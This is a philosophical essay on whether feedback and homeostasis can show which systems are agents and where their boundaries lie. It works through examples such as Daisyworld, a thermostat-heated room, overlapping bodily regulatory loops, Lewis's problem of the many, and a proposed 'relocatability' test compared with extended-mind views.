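A more elaborate example will help test ways to tighten the criterion. James Lovelock had proposed that life regulates conditions on Earth, and the biologists Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that this would take foresight or planning. Lovelock invented an imaginary planet to show that neither was needed (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008, *Daisyworld*).

Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, gave this planet bare grey ground and two kinds of daisy. White daisies reflect 75 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, grey ground 50 per cent and black daisies 25 per cent, so patches of black daisies are warmer than patches of white ones. For each kind, the area covered, α, changes according to

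dα/dt = α(xβ − γ)

where x is the share of the ground that is still bare, γ is the death rate (0.3) and β is the growth rate, which depends on the local temperature:

β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

Growth is fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C.

Black daisies do better under a dim sun because they are warmer, and they warm the planet as they spread. White daisies do better under a bright sun and cool the planet. When both kinds are present and their areas have stopped changing, xβ must equal γ for each, so both grow at the same rate. This means the black ones are as far above 22.5 °C as the white ones are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's figures, the black patches settle at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is, and about a third of the ground stays bare.

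Both kinds of daisy can survive together while the sun grows to nearly twice its initial brightness. Over that range, a lifeless planet would warm from about 5 °C to about 51 °C, but the planet with daisies cools from about 26 °C to about 19 °C because the white daisies more than make up for the stronger sun.

Watson and Lovelock stress that this system contains no physical reference temperature. They also tried to break the regulation by putting white clouds over the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet too. The white daisies died out, but the black ones went on stabilizing the temperature. Since growth slows on both sides of the optimum, a planet that keeps warming or cooling eventually reaches temperatures at which the daisies' effect on the temperature slows their own growth. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that mutation and natural selection could widen the range over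 which the daisies regulate the temperature.

Daisyworld is a set of equations, and Watson and Lovelock warned that it isn't a model of the Earth, but it doesn't need to be realistic to test a criterion. It regulates temperature far more impressively than a bathtub regulates depth, even though each daisy only grows or dies where it is.

### Making the correction independent

To exclude cases like a ball in a bowl, Nagel adopted a condition from the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The ball fails this condition because, by a law of nature, its distance from the centre determines the restoring force at every instant. In an animal, the relevant variables seem more independent. Nagel's example was the water in mammalian blood,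 which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

It isn't obvious which variables he had in mind, and Bedau tests several possibilities. The weakest requires at least two independent variables to affect the system. This excludes an idealized pendulum but not a pendulum hanging from a rubber band, whose length changes with the weather. The tub also qualifies, since anyone can turn the tap without touching the drain.

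Requiring two independent influences to do the correcting, as the kidneys and muscles do for the water level in the blood, would still admit simple systems. Bedau's example is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so that both gravity and magnetism bring the bob back. Daisyworld, with its two kinds of daisy, and a bathtub with an overflow hole also meet the requirement. The governor does not, because it corrects the engine only through the steam valve. Requiring the two influences to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but Bedau points out that it would also exclude the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other.

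A more natural reading is that the disturbance must be independent of the correction. Nagel revised this condition to make an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about, because a good regulator makes the correction depend on the disturbance. Once the engine has settled, for example, the force of the steam equals the load. Nagel's example was the governor. If we unhitch it from the engine, any spread of its arms can go with any engine speed, so the balance comes from how the parts are connected and not from a law of nature alone.

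The ball also meets this condition, plausible as it sounds. Bedau imagines breaking the bowl. Nothing then brings the ball back, so the balance depended on how the bowl and ball fitted together. We can do the same to the other examples. If we cut one side off the bathtub, the flow down the drain no longer follows the flow from the tap. If we kill the daisies, nothing offsets a brighter sun. The condition shows that structure matters in all three cases, including the bowl.

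The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that the causal path from disturbance to correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds by describing a device in which one pendulum hangs from another, a distant waterfall powers the electromagnet beneath, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the length of a rubber band. The path is very indirect, but he sees no more of a goal in this device than in an ordinary pendulum. Daisyworld would easily meet Van Gulick's condition, since its corrections work through the births and deaths of whole populations.

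Bedau's argument relies on our being sure that no pendulum, however complicated, has goals. Someone who wanted a criterion to correct our intuitions could accept the contraption as goal-directed. Nagel was less sure of these intuitions than Bedau is. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) quotes him as treating it in 1961 as an open question whether the distinction between systems that are goal-directed and those that are not has any objective basis. People once thought that falling stones and rising smoke were heading for their natural places, and they gave this up as physics improved. But accepting the contraption as goal-directed would make it harder to individuate agents, because we would have to say which of its magnets, balloons and waterfalls belong to the agent.

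### A sensor and a supply of energy

We might instead require a system to have something that measures the regulated variable and is distinct from whatever corrects it, as engineers' diagrams of control systems suggest. The diagram in Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989) shows a sensor and a comparator as separate parts, and a bowl has neither.

This requirement excludes the ball, the pendulum, the tub and Daisyworld. It probably excludes the governor too, since Weinberger notes that the angle of the arms both registers the engine's speed and works the valve. Those exclusions might be acceptable, but the requirement also excludes much of the chemistry of living cells. In *product inhibition*, which Cardoso de Andrade and colleagues describe as one of the simplest and best-known mechanisms of biochemical homeostasis, the product of a chain of reactions slows down an enzyme that helps to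 make it. The same enzyme both responds to the product and controls how much of it the cell makes.

The other obvious difference between a ball and an animal is where the energy comes from. A ball rolls back using the energy that the push gave it, and the extra water in a bathtub runs out under its own weight. But a heater correcting for a draught gets its energy from fuel, and the governor controls the flow of steam from a boiler. We could require that a corrective response draw on a separate supply of energy, with the regulated variable controlling only how much of it flows.

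This is the most promising of the physical repairs, because it explains why the ball seems so passive. But an old-fashioned light bulb also passes this test. As the filament gets hotter, its resistance rises, so less current flows and it heats up less. As it cools, more current flows. The mains supplies the energy, and the filament's temperature controls how much of it flows. Daisyworld is hard to classify, since the sun both supplies the energy and causes the disturbance.

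Requiring both a separate sensor and a separate energy supply would exclude the light bulb but not a toilet cistern, in which a float measures the water level, a valve lets in water when the float drops, and the pressure in the pipes supplies the energy. People who already think of thermostats as very simple agents may accept cisterns too. For anyone else, the criterion still admits too much, and it now also excludes the enzymes.

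Bedau thinks the ball lacks value, since nothing benefits from its return to the bottom of the bowl. Suppose an animal used a ball and bowl in its head to keep its balance. The physics would be the same, but the ball's return would now be good for the animal, and the ball and bowl would be part of something with a goal. Similarly, a plant and the whirlpool over a bathtub drain both need water to continue, but he thinks only the plant is better off for having it.

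This account of goals is plausible, but it brings back the circularity of the wider notion of homeostasis, because we have to know who benefits before we can use the account to find agents. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) finds a similar thought in mid-twentieth-century continental philosophers, who objected to cybernetics that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. If they were right, we can't identify goals first and then use them to find the agent. We might still identify the beneficiary physically, for instance as whatever maintains itself, but that would add a further criterion rather than refine the notion of feedback.

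### Steadiness without a feedback loop

Living things also have ways of keeping quantities steady that don't use negative feedback. Cardoso de Andrade and colleagues report four mechanisms that Reed and colleagues had analysed in the metabolism of folate, a B vitamin, and methionine, an amino acid. One is product inhibition, a feedback mechanism. The others include *feedforward excitation* and *parallel inhibition*, and all four can produce near-perfect homeostasis.

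Feedforward excitation can work as follows. A cell makes a product from some raw material, and the raw material also activates the enzyme that removes the product. If I is the supply of raw material, x the amount of product and c a constant, then in a simple case

dx/dt = I − cIx

and x settles at 1/c. If the supply doubles, the cell makes the product twice as fast and removes each molecule of it twice as readily, so the amount stays the same. The product still drains away faster when there is more of it, like water in a tub, and its level wouldn't settle otherwise. But that loop doesn't explain why the level is the same for different supplies.

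Product inhibition, the feedback mechanism in this comparison, is the less exact of the two. As long as more raw material speeds up the reaction, the level at which the product settles always shifts at least slightly with the supply.

The heated room can work by feedforward too. Suppose the heater takes its signal from a thermometer outside the house, and its heating is a(S − O). It gives more heat on colder days, whatever the temperature indoors. The equation for the room becomes

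dT/dt = −a(T − O) + a(S − O) = −a(T − S)

and the air settles at exactly 20 °C, however cold it is outside. This works only if whoever installs the heater knows how fast the walls leak heat, and only against disturbances that the outdoor thermometer can detect. If guests give off enough heat to warm the air by half a degree an hour, the room settles at 25 °C. With the indoor thermostat, they would have raised its temperature by only half a degree.

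This room still has a feedback loop, because warmer air loses heat faster through the walls. But the loop doesn't pass through the heater or its thermometer. If we drew the agent's boundary by tracing the loop, we would include the air and the walls and leave out the only equipment that responds to the weather.

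## How many homeostatic systems can be drawn in one web of causes?

Even if we grant that the thermostat regulates the room, we can't tell from the loop which set of parts is the regulator. To see how large the problem is, we can draw the room as a causal graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects.

The loop has three variables: the temperature of the air by the strip, the bend of the strip, and the heater's output. We can draw seven more variables around it. The outdoor temperature, the number of guests, and whether the window is open all affect the air temperature. Cloud cover affects the outdoor temperature, and the number of invitations affects the number of guests. The position of the lever and the gas pressure in the pipes affect the heater's output. For now, nobody touches the lever or the window.

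If any set of variables that contains the whole loop qualifies as a homeostatic system, then each of the other seven variables can be in or out, and the number of candidate systems is

2⁷ = 128

A loop of k variables in a graph of n gives 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ candidate sets. With thirty variables, still a crude picture of a room, a loop of three gives 2²⁷, or about 134 million. More loops mean more candidates. If a graph of ten variables contained two separate loops of three, 240 sets would include at least one of them.

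Most of these sets, such as the loop plus the number of invitations, are implausible candidates for an agent. The criterion was supposed to explain why, but so far it doesn't, so we need a further rule.

### Smallest, largest, connected

The obvious rule is to take the smallest set and keep only what the loop can't do without. That seems to give us the temperature, the strip and the heater, which is a sensible answer apart from the air, since most people would call the air part of the surroundings. Unfortunately the air also has a shorter loop of its own, through the heat it loses to the walls. So the smallest set with negative feedback is the air temperature alone, with no thermostat at all. Many things that settle have a loop like this, so the rule would often break a regulator up into single variables that damp themselves. (If we had counted one-variable loops from the start, every set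 containing the air temperature would have qualified, which is 512 of the 1,024 possible sets.)

A rule against loops with only one variable would give different answers depending on how we describe the system. In the earlier equation for the heated room, the strip and the heater respond instantly, so they have no variables of their own. The term k(S − T) represents the whole thermostat, and it has the same form as the term for the leak through the walls, −a(T − O). The rule would therefore exclude the thermostat under this description, but admit it if we included the strip's short delay.

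The opposite rule is to take the largest set. Read literally, that means all ten variables, including invitations. A more careful version takes the largest group in which every variable affects every other, directly or through a chain. Its advantage is that these groups never partly overlap, so each variable belongs to exactly one. In our drawing, this version gives only the loop of three.

This rule includes too much once we let the occupant move the lever. His comfort now depends on the air and affects the lever, so he and the lever join the group. He works to pay for the gas, and a cold night affects how well he works, so his employer joins too. Wolves and deer would also be one system, because an increase in deer feeds more wolves, which then reduce the number of deer. As we add more causes to the drawing, the rule includes more of the surroundings.

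A third idea is to require the parts to be in causal contact, which removes sets such as the loop plus the cloud cover without the outdoor temperature. Three of the four ways to include or omit those two variables remain: neither, both, or the outdoor temperature alone. Three also remain for guests and invitations. The window, the lever and the gas pressure each connect directly to the loop, so each can still be included or omitted. That leaves 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 72, of the original 128 sets. In the larger drawing, if all 27 extra variables connected directly to the loop, the requirement wouldn't remove any of the 134 million sets.

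### Naming what stays steady

There is a better way to get rid of idle variables, and it comes from the mathematics of biochemical networks. Lin, Antoneli and Wang (2026), in *Automated Classification of Homeostasis Structure in Input-Output Networks*, begin with a network in which someone has named an input, where the disturbance enters, and an output, which may or may not stay steady. They keep only the variables that the input affects and that affect the output in turn, and call these the *core*. Then they ask when a small change in the input would leave the output where it was, which they write as

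x′(I) = 0

where x is the settled value of the output and I is the disturbance. This happens when a certain determinant, a number that depends on how strongly the variables affect one another, equals zero. The determinant breaks into factors in only one way, and each factor belongs to a definite part of the network. So the method gives a unique list of the parts that could produce homeostasis. Some of them balance different paths from the input to the output, as in feedforward. Others form cycles attached to those paths, as in feedback.

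In the room, the weather acts directly on the air, so the air temperature is both input and output. The core then contains only variables that share a loop with the air temperature, which excludes the invitations and clouds. There are two factors, one for the strip and one for the heater. Either factor can be zero only if its part has no tendency to drift back after being moved. A gas valve that stays where the last push left it would meet this condition, and that amounts to integral control. The room's ordinary thermostat has no such part, which fits the earlier result that the room's air shifts by 1 degree when the outdoor temperature shifts by 10.

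This fix reduces 128 candidates to one without an arbitrary rule about size. But somebody has to choose the disturbance and the steady quantity first, and the answer changes with the choice. If the disturbance is a change in cloud cover, the core includes the clouds and the outdoor temperature; if it is a change in invitations, the core includes the invitations and the guests instead. The choice is harmless for Lin and colleagues, who set out to explain how a known quantity stays steady, but someone looking for an agent doesn't yet know whose steadiness to ask about.

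### Too many loops

So far the room has had one main loop. Ashby pointed out that if four parts each affect the other three, they form twenty circuits, and that we could know all twenty and still not know everything about how the whole behaves. The four units of his homeostat are connected this way. Ten such parts would form 1,112,073 circuits. He concluded that feedback is a useful idea for two parts but becomes artificial when many parts interact, which is a problem for anyone who wants to identify agents by their loops.

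This problem also arises in working models. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (Eberlein and Schoenberg, 2020) reports 19 feedback loops in a model of a growing market, 104 in a model of service quality and 494 in a model of economic cycles. Jay Forrester's 1969 model of a city has 43,722,744. Many loops in large models are nearly the same. For example, two of the more important ones in the service model differ only in a short stretch about filling vacancies.

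We could count only the loops that contribute most to a model's behaviour. Eberlein and Schoenberg score each link by how much a change in one variable contributes to a change in the next, and multiply the scores around a loop. Their search of the city model finds 20,172 loops, of which fewer than 200 each account for at least 0.1 per cent of the behaviour. That is a large reduction, but the 0.1 per cent threshold is a choice, and 200 loops are still a lot if we hoped to find one agent. The ranking also changes as a simulation runs. *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) adds that changing a model's parameters changes which loops are important, and so which ones the search finds.

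Their example of an arms race also counts against the smallest-set rule. Countries A, B and C each set a weapons target based on how many the other two have. A wants as many as B and 90 per cent as many as C. B wants as many as A and 110 per cent as many as C. C wants 110 per cent as many as A and 90 per cent as many as B. Around any loop between two countries, an increase comes back the same size or slightly smaller, so those loops alone would never produce steady growth. But if A's increase prompts C, C's prompts B, and B's prompts A, it comes back 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 = 1.21 times as large. In the long run, the loops through all three countries dominate. The example involves positive feedback rather than homeostasis, but it shows that the shortest loops can leave out the one that explains what happens.

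A loop in a diagram may also never run. Eberlein and Schoenberg describe two growing quantities, each of which affects the other only while its own size is within a certain range. Every link is active at some time, but the two links between the quantities are never active together, so the loop through both quantities never runs. The room's loop is also idle on a summer day when the air stays above 20 degrees. If we drew the agent's boundary around only the loops that are running, the room would contain no agent until the air cooled below 20 degrees.

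Feedback loops that touch also form a larger feedback loop, as Hall (2018) notes in *Cognition in Dynamical Systems*, a theory of how networks form patterns through positive feedback. Hall calls a loop *coherent* if it has no smaller loop inside it. If we counted only coherent loops, we would find a great many in a dog, but none would be the whole dog. To count joined loops as well, we would need to know where to stop joining them.

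### Loops that share a body

This choice is hard in living bodies because their loops share organs. When a person gets hot, blood vessels in the skin open, and blood flow through the skin can rise from about 250 millilitres a minute to 6 or 8 litres, according to *The Emerging Role of Endothelial Ion Channels*, a review of the body's smallest blood vessels. The extra blood carries heat to the surface. But opening so many vessels tends to lower blood pressure, so the skin affects both the temperature loop and the pressure loop. During exercise in the heat, the working muscles compete with the skin for blood. *Difference in the integrated effects of sympathetic vasoconstriction and local vasodilation* points out that even a healthy heart couldn't pump enough to fill all these vessels if they opened fully, so the body has to hold them partly closed.

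After exercise, the temperature loop and the blood pressure loop work against each other. In the first hour of rest, people lose only about half of the heat they gained. *Mechanisms underlying the postexercise baroreceptor‐mediated suppression of heat loss* attributes this partly to the body's pressure sensors, whose signals reduce blood flow to the skin. These signals may also reduce sweating, though study results conflict.

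A hormone can also serve more than one homeostatic system, which Goldstein (2024) calls *effector sharing* in *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory*. Vasopressin, for example, narrows blood vessels and makes the kidneys retain water. When a patient goes into shock, the body releases vasopressin to support blood pressure, and the retained water can dilute the sodium in the blood to an abnormal level. The adrenaline system likewise helps regulate both blood pressure and blood sugar, which is why patients in shock often have high blood sugar.

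We might count each homeostatic loop as an agent. A dog would then contain separate agents for temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar, which share some of the same vessels and hormones. This isn't absurd, since Levin allows selves to overlap. But if combinations of connected loops also count, those three loops give seven candidates: each loop alone, each pair, and all three. Ten loops that all share organs would give 1,023. We also have no fixed list of loops. Goldstein calls the body's regulators metaphorical constructs, and notes that one could postulate a "nocistat" for pain and even a "psychostat" for equanimity.

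Most people would rather say that only the whole body is an agent. To justify that, we need a reason to group all the loops inside the skin and leave out those beyond it. Part of the reason is that Ashby's essential variables tend to fail together. An astronaut's cabin pressure nearly passes the same test, since she dies if it fails. We could exclude the cabin by requiring failure to spread both ways, because the cabin stays pressurized after she dies. But if she has to keep the pumps running herself, the cabin loses pressure when she dies, so this test would count it as part of the agent, along with her heart and lungs.

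### Choosing the variables

All these counts assume that someone has already listed the variables. Ashby thought the only workable way to define a system was as a list of variables that an observer selects. Pointing at a pendulum isn't enough, because a pendulum also has a temperature, an electrical conductivity, a film of moisture and some bacteria on its surface. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, concludes that a system in this sense is the observer's construct.

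Ashby didn't think every list of variables would do, however. Suppose an experimenter pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum 30 degrees to one side and lets go. A quarter of a second later it is at 10 degrees, and a quarter of a second after that it is at 24 degrees on the other side. If she instead releases it from rest at 10 degrees, then a quarter of a second later it is at 3 degrees on the same side. The angle alone doesn't determine what comes next, so she has to add the speed to her list.

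This test is sound and rejects lists that are too short, but it is much less effective against lists that are too long. If the pendulum's angle and speed predict their own future, then adding the temperature of a cup of tea cooling in the kitchen next door gives a longer list that also predicts its own future, as long as the kitchen stays at the same temperature.

We can also combine variables into new ones. Take two unheated rooms with a wall between them, and let x and y be how many degrees each is above the outdoor temperature. Each room loses heat to the outside and exchanges heat with the other:

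dx/dt = −0.1x − 0.2(x − y)

dy/dt = −0.1y − 0.2(y − x)

Each temperature affects the other, so a rule about causal contact treats the rooms as one system. Now describe the same rooms by their average temperature, m, and the difference between them, d. The equations become

dm/dt = −0.1m

dd/dt = −0.5d

Here the average and the difference have no effect on each other, and each returns to zero at its own rate. So we now have two unconnected systems instead of one, although nothing in the rooms has changed. Any weighted sum of x and y also settles at zero, so there are infinitely many variables we could choose.

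Restricting ourselves to natural variables excludes oddities like "the temperature of one room plus three times that of the other", but it still allows the average of the two temperatures and the difference between them. Both are natural quantities, and a heating engineer might well prefer them.

### Does the room regulate the thermostat?

Even people who agreed on the loop of three variables would have to decide which part regulates and which part is regulated. Commenters on an online forum credit John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, with the observation that we can think of the thermostat as optimizing its environment, or of the environment as optimizing the thermostat.

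By Powers's test, the heating is a controlled quantity and the room controls it. With the outdoor temperature at 0 °C and the lever at 20, the air settles at 18 °C and the heater supplies 1.8 degrees of warming an hour. Moving the lever to 22 would double the heating to 3.6 if the air by the strip stayed at 18. But the air warms, the strip bends back, and the heating settles at 1.98. The room has cancelled 90 per cent of the disturbance to the heater, just as the heater cancels 90 per cent of a change in the weather. The weather sets the level that the heating returns to, as the lever does for the air temperature.

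There are six ways to divide three variables into a regulator and something it regulates, and the loop alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. The supply of energy gives some reason to prefer the usual description, since the strip uses very little energy to control a large flow of heat, and the air has no similar power over the strip. That wouldn't help with two people walking side by side who both adjust their pace to stay together, because each can correctly treat the other as the environment.

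One could also object that a real agent stores a model of the world and searches for actions that serve its goals, which neither the room nor the thermostat does. This may be a good account of agents, but it uses something other than homeostasis to decide which systems are agents.

### One cat or a thousand and one

Philosophers have a similar difficulty with ordinary objects, which they call *the problem of the many*. Peter Unger introduced it under that name in 1980, and David Lewis gave the best-known version in *Many, but almost one* (1993). A cloud is a swarm of droplets that gradually thins out, so many slightly different sets of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. Lewis also used a cat called Tibbles, alone on a mat. If Tibbles has 1,000 hairs, we can consider the whole cat, and also all of the cat except for any one hair, which makes 1,001 candidates. The following claims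 all seem true:

1. There is exactly one cat on the mat.
2. Each candidate is an object, and no two are the same object.
3. The candidates are so alike that if one is a cat, they all are.
4. If several different objects on the mat are cats, there are several cats on the mat.

These claims can't all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* divides the puzzle more finely, into eight inconsistent claims, and groups the replies by which claim they reject. If we replace the cat with "the thing that regulates this room", and the hairs with guests, clouds and walls, we get the puzzle about homeostasis.

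Unger accepted that there are no clouds or cats. One could similarly reply that there are no homeostatic agents, which some people would accept about thermostats but few would accept about dogs. Others accept that there are many overlapping objects where we normally count one. Hud Hudson argued that if millions of almost identical people sit in one chair, none of them can raise an arm unless all the others do, so it seems that at most one of them acts freely. Ned Markosian held that it is a brute fact which collections of parts make up an object. He could be right, but that would give us no way to tell which collection is the agent.

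A less drastic reply is that "cat" is a vague word. We can make it precise in many ways, each of which picks out exactly one of the candidates. So "there is one cat on the mat" is true whichever way we choose, even though no particular candidate is definitely the cat. Lewis compared this to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse.

This works well for a dog, because we were already sure that there was one dog. With a termite colony, we wanted to use the criterion to find the number of agents, so we can't assume that number in order to make the word precise. It is also clear which variables belong to each of the 128 sets, so the causal graph isn't vague in the same way. Jones (2010), in *Too Many Cats*, observes that Unger started from plausible claims about the boundaries of ordinary objects, and that Lewis later brought vagueness into the puzzle. The puzzle about homeostasis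 is closer to Unger's version.

Some philosophers think that "cat" and "cloud" are *maximal* words, meaning that a large part of a cat isn't itself a cat. This neatly disposes of Tibbles minus one hair. For regulators, though, it is the largest-set rule again. A cloud thins out into clear sky, but the web of causes around a heater continues through the occupant to his employer. The rule would also stop us from counting a cell as an agent inside an animal. (One could instead score the overlapping sets on some scale and keep the winner, as integrated information theory does.)

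Lewis's other reply was that the cats are many but *almost one*. They share nearly all their parts, and in everyday life we count almost identical things as one. The usual counterexample is a house with an attached garage. It may be unclear whether the garage is part of the house, but there is clearly only one house. Yet the house with the garage and the house without it are far from identical. The heated room raises the same problem, since the strip and heater with the walls include several tonnes of brick that the strip and heater alone do not.

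Dan López de Sa, who defends this side of Lewis's view in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014), suggests that we often count by overlap, so there is one house if some house overlaps all the others. Counted this way, the room's 128 candidates are one, because they all contain the same loop. But a dog's temperature and pressure loops would also count as one just because they share the skin, and so would two astronauts who share a cabin, if both astronauts' loops run through it.

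C. S. Sutton (2015) offered a refinement that fits regulators better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks the count depends on whether overlapping things have the same function, so things with very different functions count as two even if they share much of their material.

Two candidates are harmless duplicates if they succeed and fail together, and serious rivals if one can succeed while the other fails. Adding the clouds or the invitations to the loop doesn't change what it keeps steady, so we can say there is one regulator and leave its exact membership open without losing anything. In the cooling athlete, narrowing the skin's blood vessels helps maintain blood pressure but hinders cooling, so the pressure and temperature loops are two regulators even though they share the skin.

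Candidates can also be rivals when one lies wholly inside the other. One candidate is the strip, the heater and the air. A larger one adds the occupant, who turns the lever down to 16 °C when he goes to bed at eleven. If the smaller set's goal is 20 °C, the room fails to meet it all night, but if the larger set's goal is the occupant's comfort, nothing has gone wrong. An observer who picked the wrong set would make bad predictions about what happens at bedtime.

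Sutton's approach doesn't settle every case. The strip and heater fail on the same evenings whether or not we include the air and walls, so all these sets count as duplicates. But people who disagree about where the agent ends disagree about which of these sets is the agent. A builder could move the strip and heater to another house, where they would regulate the air again, but would have to leave the walls behind.

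## Does it help to require that the system can be moved?

We could choose between these sets by asking what the builder would have to take in his van to do the same job in another house. If he installs the strip and heater there, they will warm a room with different air, walls and guests. Perhaps the regulator consists of the parts he has to take.

We can call this property *relocatability*. A candidate system has it if, when coupled to most surroundings in some stated class, it again brings the same kind of variable into its range. The variable only has to be of the same kind, because equipment moved to a new house no longer affects the air in the old one. The system must also bring the variable into range itself. A brick carried from one well-heated house to the next is always in a warm room, but it lacks relocatability because it doesn't warm the rooms.

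### The second house

Suppose the range is 16 to 20 °C, and the outdoor temperature varies from 0 to 10 °C. With the heater that gives more heat the colder the air is, the old room stayed between 18 and 19 °C. The new room is the same size but loses heat twice as fast, so the leak, a, is 0.2 per hour. The earlier equation now gives

T = (0.2 × O + 0.9 × 20) / (0.2 + 0.9)

which is 16.4 °C when it is freezing outside and 18.2 °C when it is 10 °C. The equipment passes in this room. In a draughty shed with a leak of 2 per hour, the air would settle at 6.2 °C on the freezing day and 13.1 °C on the milder one, so there it fails. Whether the equipment is relocatable depends on how many places in the class are like the shed.

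No single part passes in a room like this. The strip alone bends back and forth without warming anything. The heater alone, at the steady setting that kept the old room at 18 °C on a freezing day, keeps the new room at only 9 °C. A sack of air from the old house soon settles at the temperature of whichever room the builder empties it into. Excluding the air matters because it was the smallest set with negative feedback, which is why the smallest-set rule failed.

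Requiring that the system can be moved also narrows down the 128 candidates. The builder can't take the clouds or the weather, he leaves the window in the wall, and the new house has its own gas supply. He could bring the guests and the equipment would still work, so we need a second rule that excludes anything he could have left behind without making the system fail. That leaves the strip, the lever that sets its target, and the heater.

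None of the 128 candidates was this set, because we required each one to contain the whole loop, including the air. Under the new approach, the loop still shows that something is regulating the temperature, but the regulator is only the part of the loop that has to be moved, and the new house can supply the rest.

### Which side is regulating?

Moving the equipment also helps with the puzzle of whether the room regulates the thermostat. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville raised this puzzle in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* (1982) and concluded that which part is the controller depends on one's point of view.

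We can test whether the room regulates heating without moving it, by connecting it to other equipment. A lamp, a television or an electric fire with only an on switch warms the air but keeps giving out the same heat, so the room brings nothing into range. The strip and heater, in contrast, work in most enclosed spaces.

This breaks the symmetry, but only if we describe the surroundings in a certain way. Suppose we describe the room's surroundings as heaters with thermostats, all set to 20 °C. On a freezing day, a heater that responds less than half as strongly as the original (k = 0.4) settles at 1.6 degrees of warming an hour, and one that responds about twice as strongly (k = 1.9) settles at 1.9. The original settled at 1.8, so the room now seems to hold the heating within a narrow range whichever heater we connect to it.

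The best reply is that this class contains only things that already respond to temperature in the right way. Most enclosed spaces warm up when we heat them, but few appliances give out less heat when they get warmer. If we choose the classes without first checking for thermostats, the equipment passes the test and the room fails it. Glanville's point still holds in a weaker form, because someone has to choose the classes.

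### Portable minds

Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar requirement. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, hold that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers say we should count this as thinking, because we would if the same process happened in the head.

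In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognitive processes have to be portable. On this view, the mind is a package of abilities that a person can bring to any task anywhere, and a screen or a pocket calculator is an optional extra. They agree that the brain and body form such a package, and that it is worth studying in its own right, but they deny that something detachable cannot be part of the mind. If people could one day plug extra memory into their brains, the memory would be part of their thinking while it was plugged in.

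Requiring portability also doesn't put the agent's boundary at the skin. Clark and Chalmers mention people who count on their fingers, and the engineer who goes everywhere with a slide rule on his belt. They think the real requirement is *reliable coupling*, meaning that a resource is generally there when someone needs it. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas his counterpart Inga remembers it. Neither resource is always available, since Otto can't use the notebook in the shower and Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep.

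Relocatability and reliable coupling both count Otto's notebook as part of the agent. If he moves to another city without it, he can't find his way to the places he wrote down, and a blank notebook from a local shop won't help. The two criteria give different results for the air in the heated room. Air has been available to the strip at every moment since someone screwed the thermostat to the wall, so the coupling could hardly be more reliable, but the air stays behind when the thermostat is moved. Bateson's blind man is an intermediate case, because any stick would do, but he wouldn't find one on most streets.

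Relocatability seems a better guide than reliable coupling to where a regulator ends. Almost everything a system depends on is reliably there, or the system wouldn't have lasted, so a test based on reliable coupling tends to count the surroundings as part of the system. Adams and Aizawa make a related complaint about minds in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. The joke is less damaging to a claim about regulators, because we can count a heater as part of a regulator even though it doesn't regulate anything on its own.

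### The same person in another laboratory

The philosopher Robert Rupert draws the boundary of the mind around what persists while the surroundings change. In *What Is a Cognitive System?* (2019), he points out that psychologists study the same people with many different materials and find consistent patterns, for example in how people follow a story or come to believe a claim they have heard repeatedly. This success would be hard to explain without a fairly stable system inside the skin. Once we accept that system, he argues, we can explain what people do with Scrabble tiles by describing how the system uses them. A theory that counts the tiles as part of the mind still has to include the inner system and the tiles, and it adds a larger system that explains nothing more.

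That argument doesn't show what holds the inner system together. Rupert proposes a measure that takes no account of where anything is:

1. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive contribution to a person's intelligent behaviour, and form every group of two or more.
2. For each group and each form of behaviour, work out how likely some members are to contribute when all the others do.
3. Rank these probabilities and look for a natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
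4. Count how often each mechanism appears above the gap. The ones that appear often make up the cognitive system.

The number of probabilities grows quickly. In Rupert's example, four mechanisms help a person avoid obstacles, three for vision and one for movement, and these give 50 probabilities for that one form of behaviour.

A slide rule does badly on this measure because it helps only with calculation, whereas the brain mechanism that detects edges helps with many tasks, in combination with many different mechanisms. Rupert allows that a phone might qualify if its owner used it for enough different things, so a part doesn't have to be inside the skin to count.

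Rupert considers oxygen and light, which both contribute to what a person does and are nearly always present. He excludes oxygen because it supports digestion as much as thought. He excludes light, despite its special contribution to vision, because each bit of light contributes only once, whereas a mechanism contributes repeatedly. In the heated room, the argument about light could also exclude the air that drifts past the strip, but not the walls, which are the same every winter. Relocatability therefore excludes more here than Rupert's argument does.

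Rupert first based the probabilities on a person's past. De Brigard (2017), in *Cognitive systems and the changing brain*, criticizes his account, partly because the areas of the brain that people use for some tasks shift towards the front as they age. On his original account, a mechanism that someone used heavily at 20 might still count at 70, when it no longer does anything. In response, Rupert proposes looking at what each mechanism *would* contribute in realistic situations. Relocatability needs the same amendment, because the strip and heater regulate nothing while they are in the van, but they would if someone installed them.

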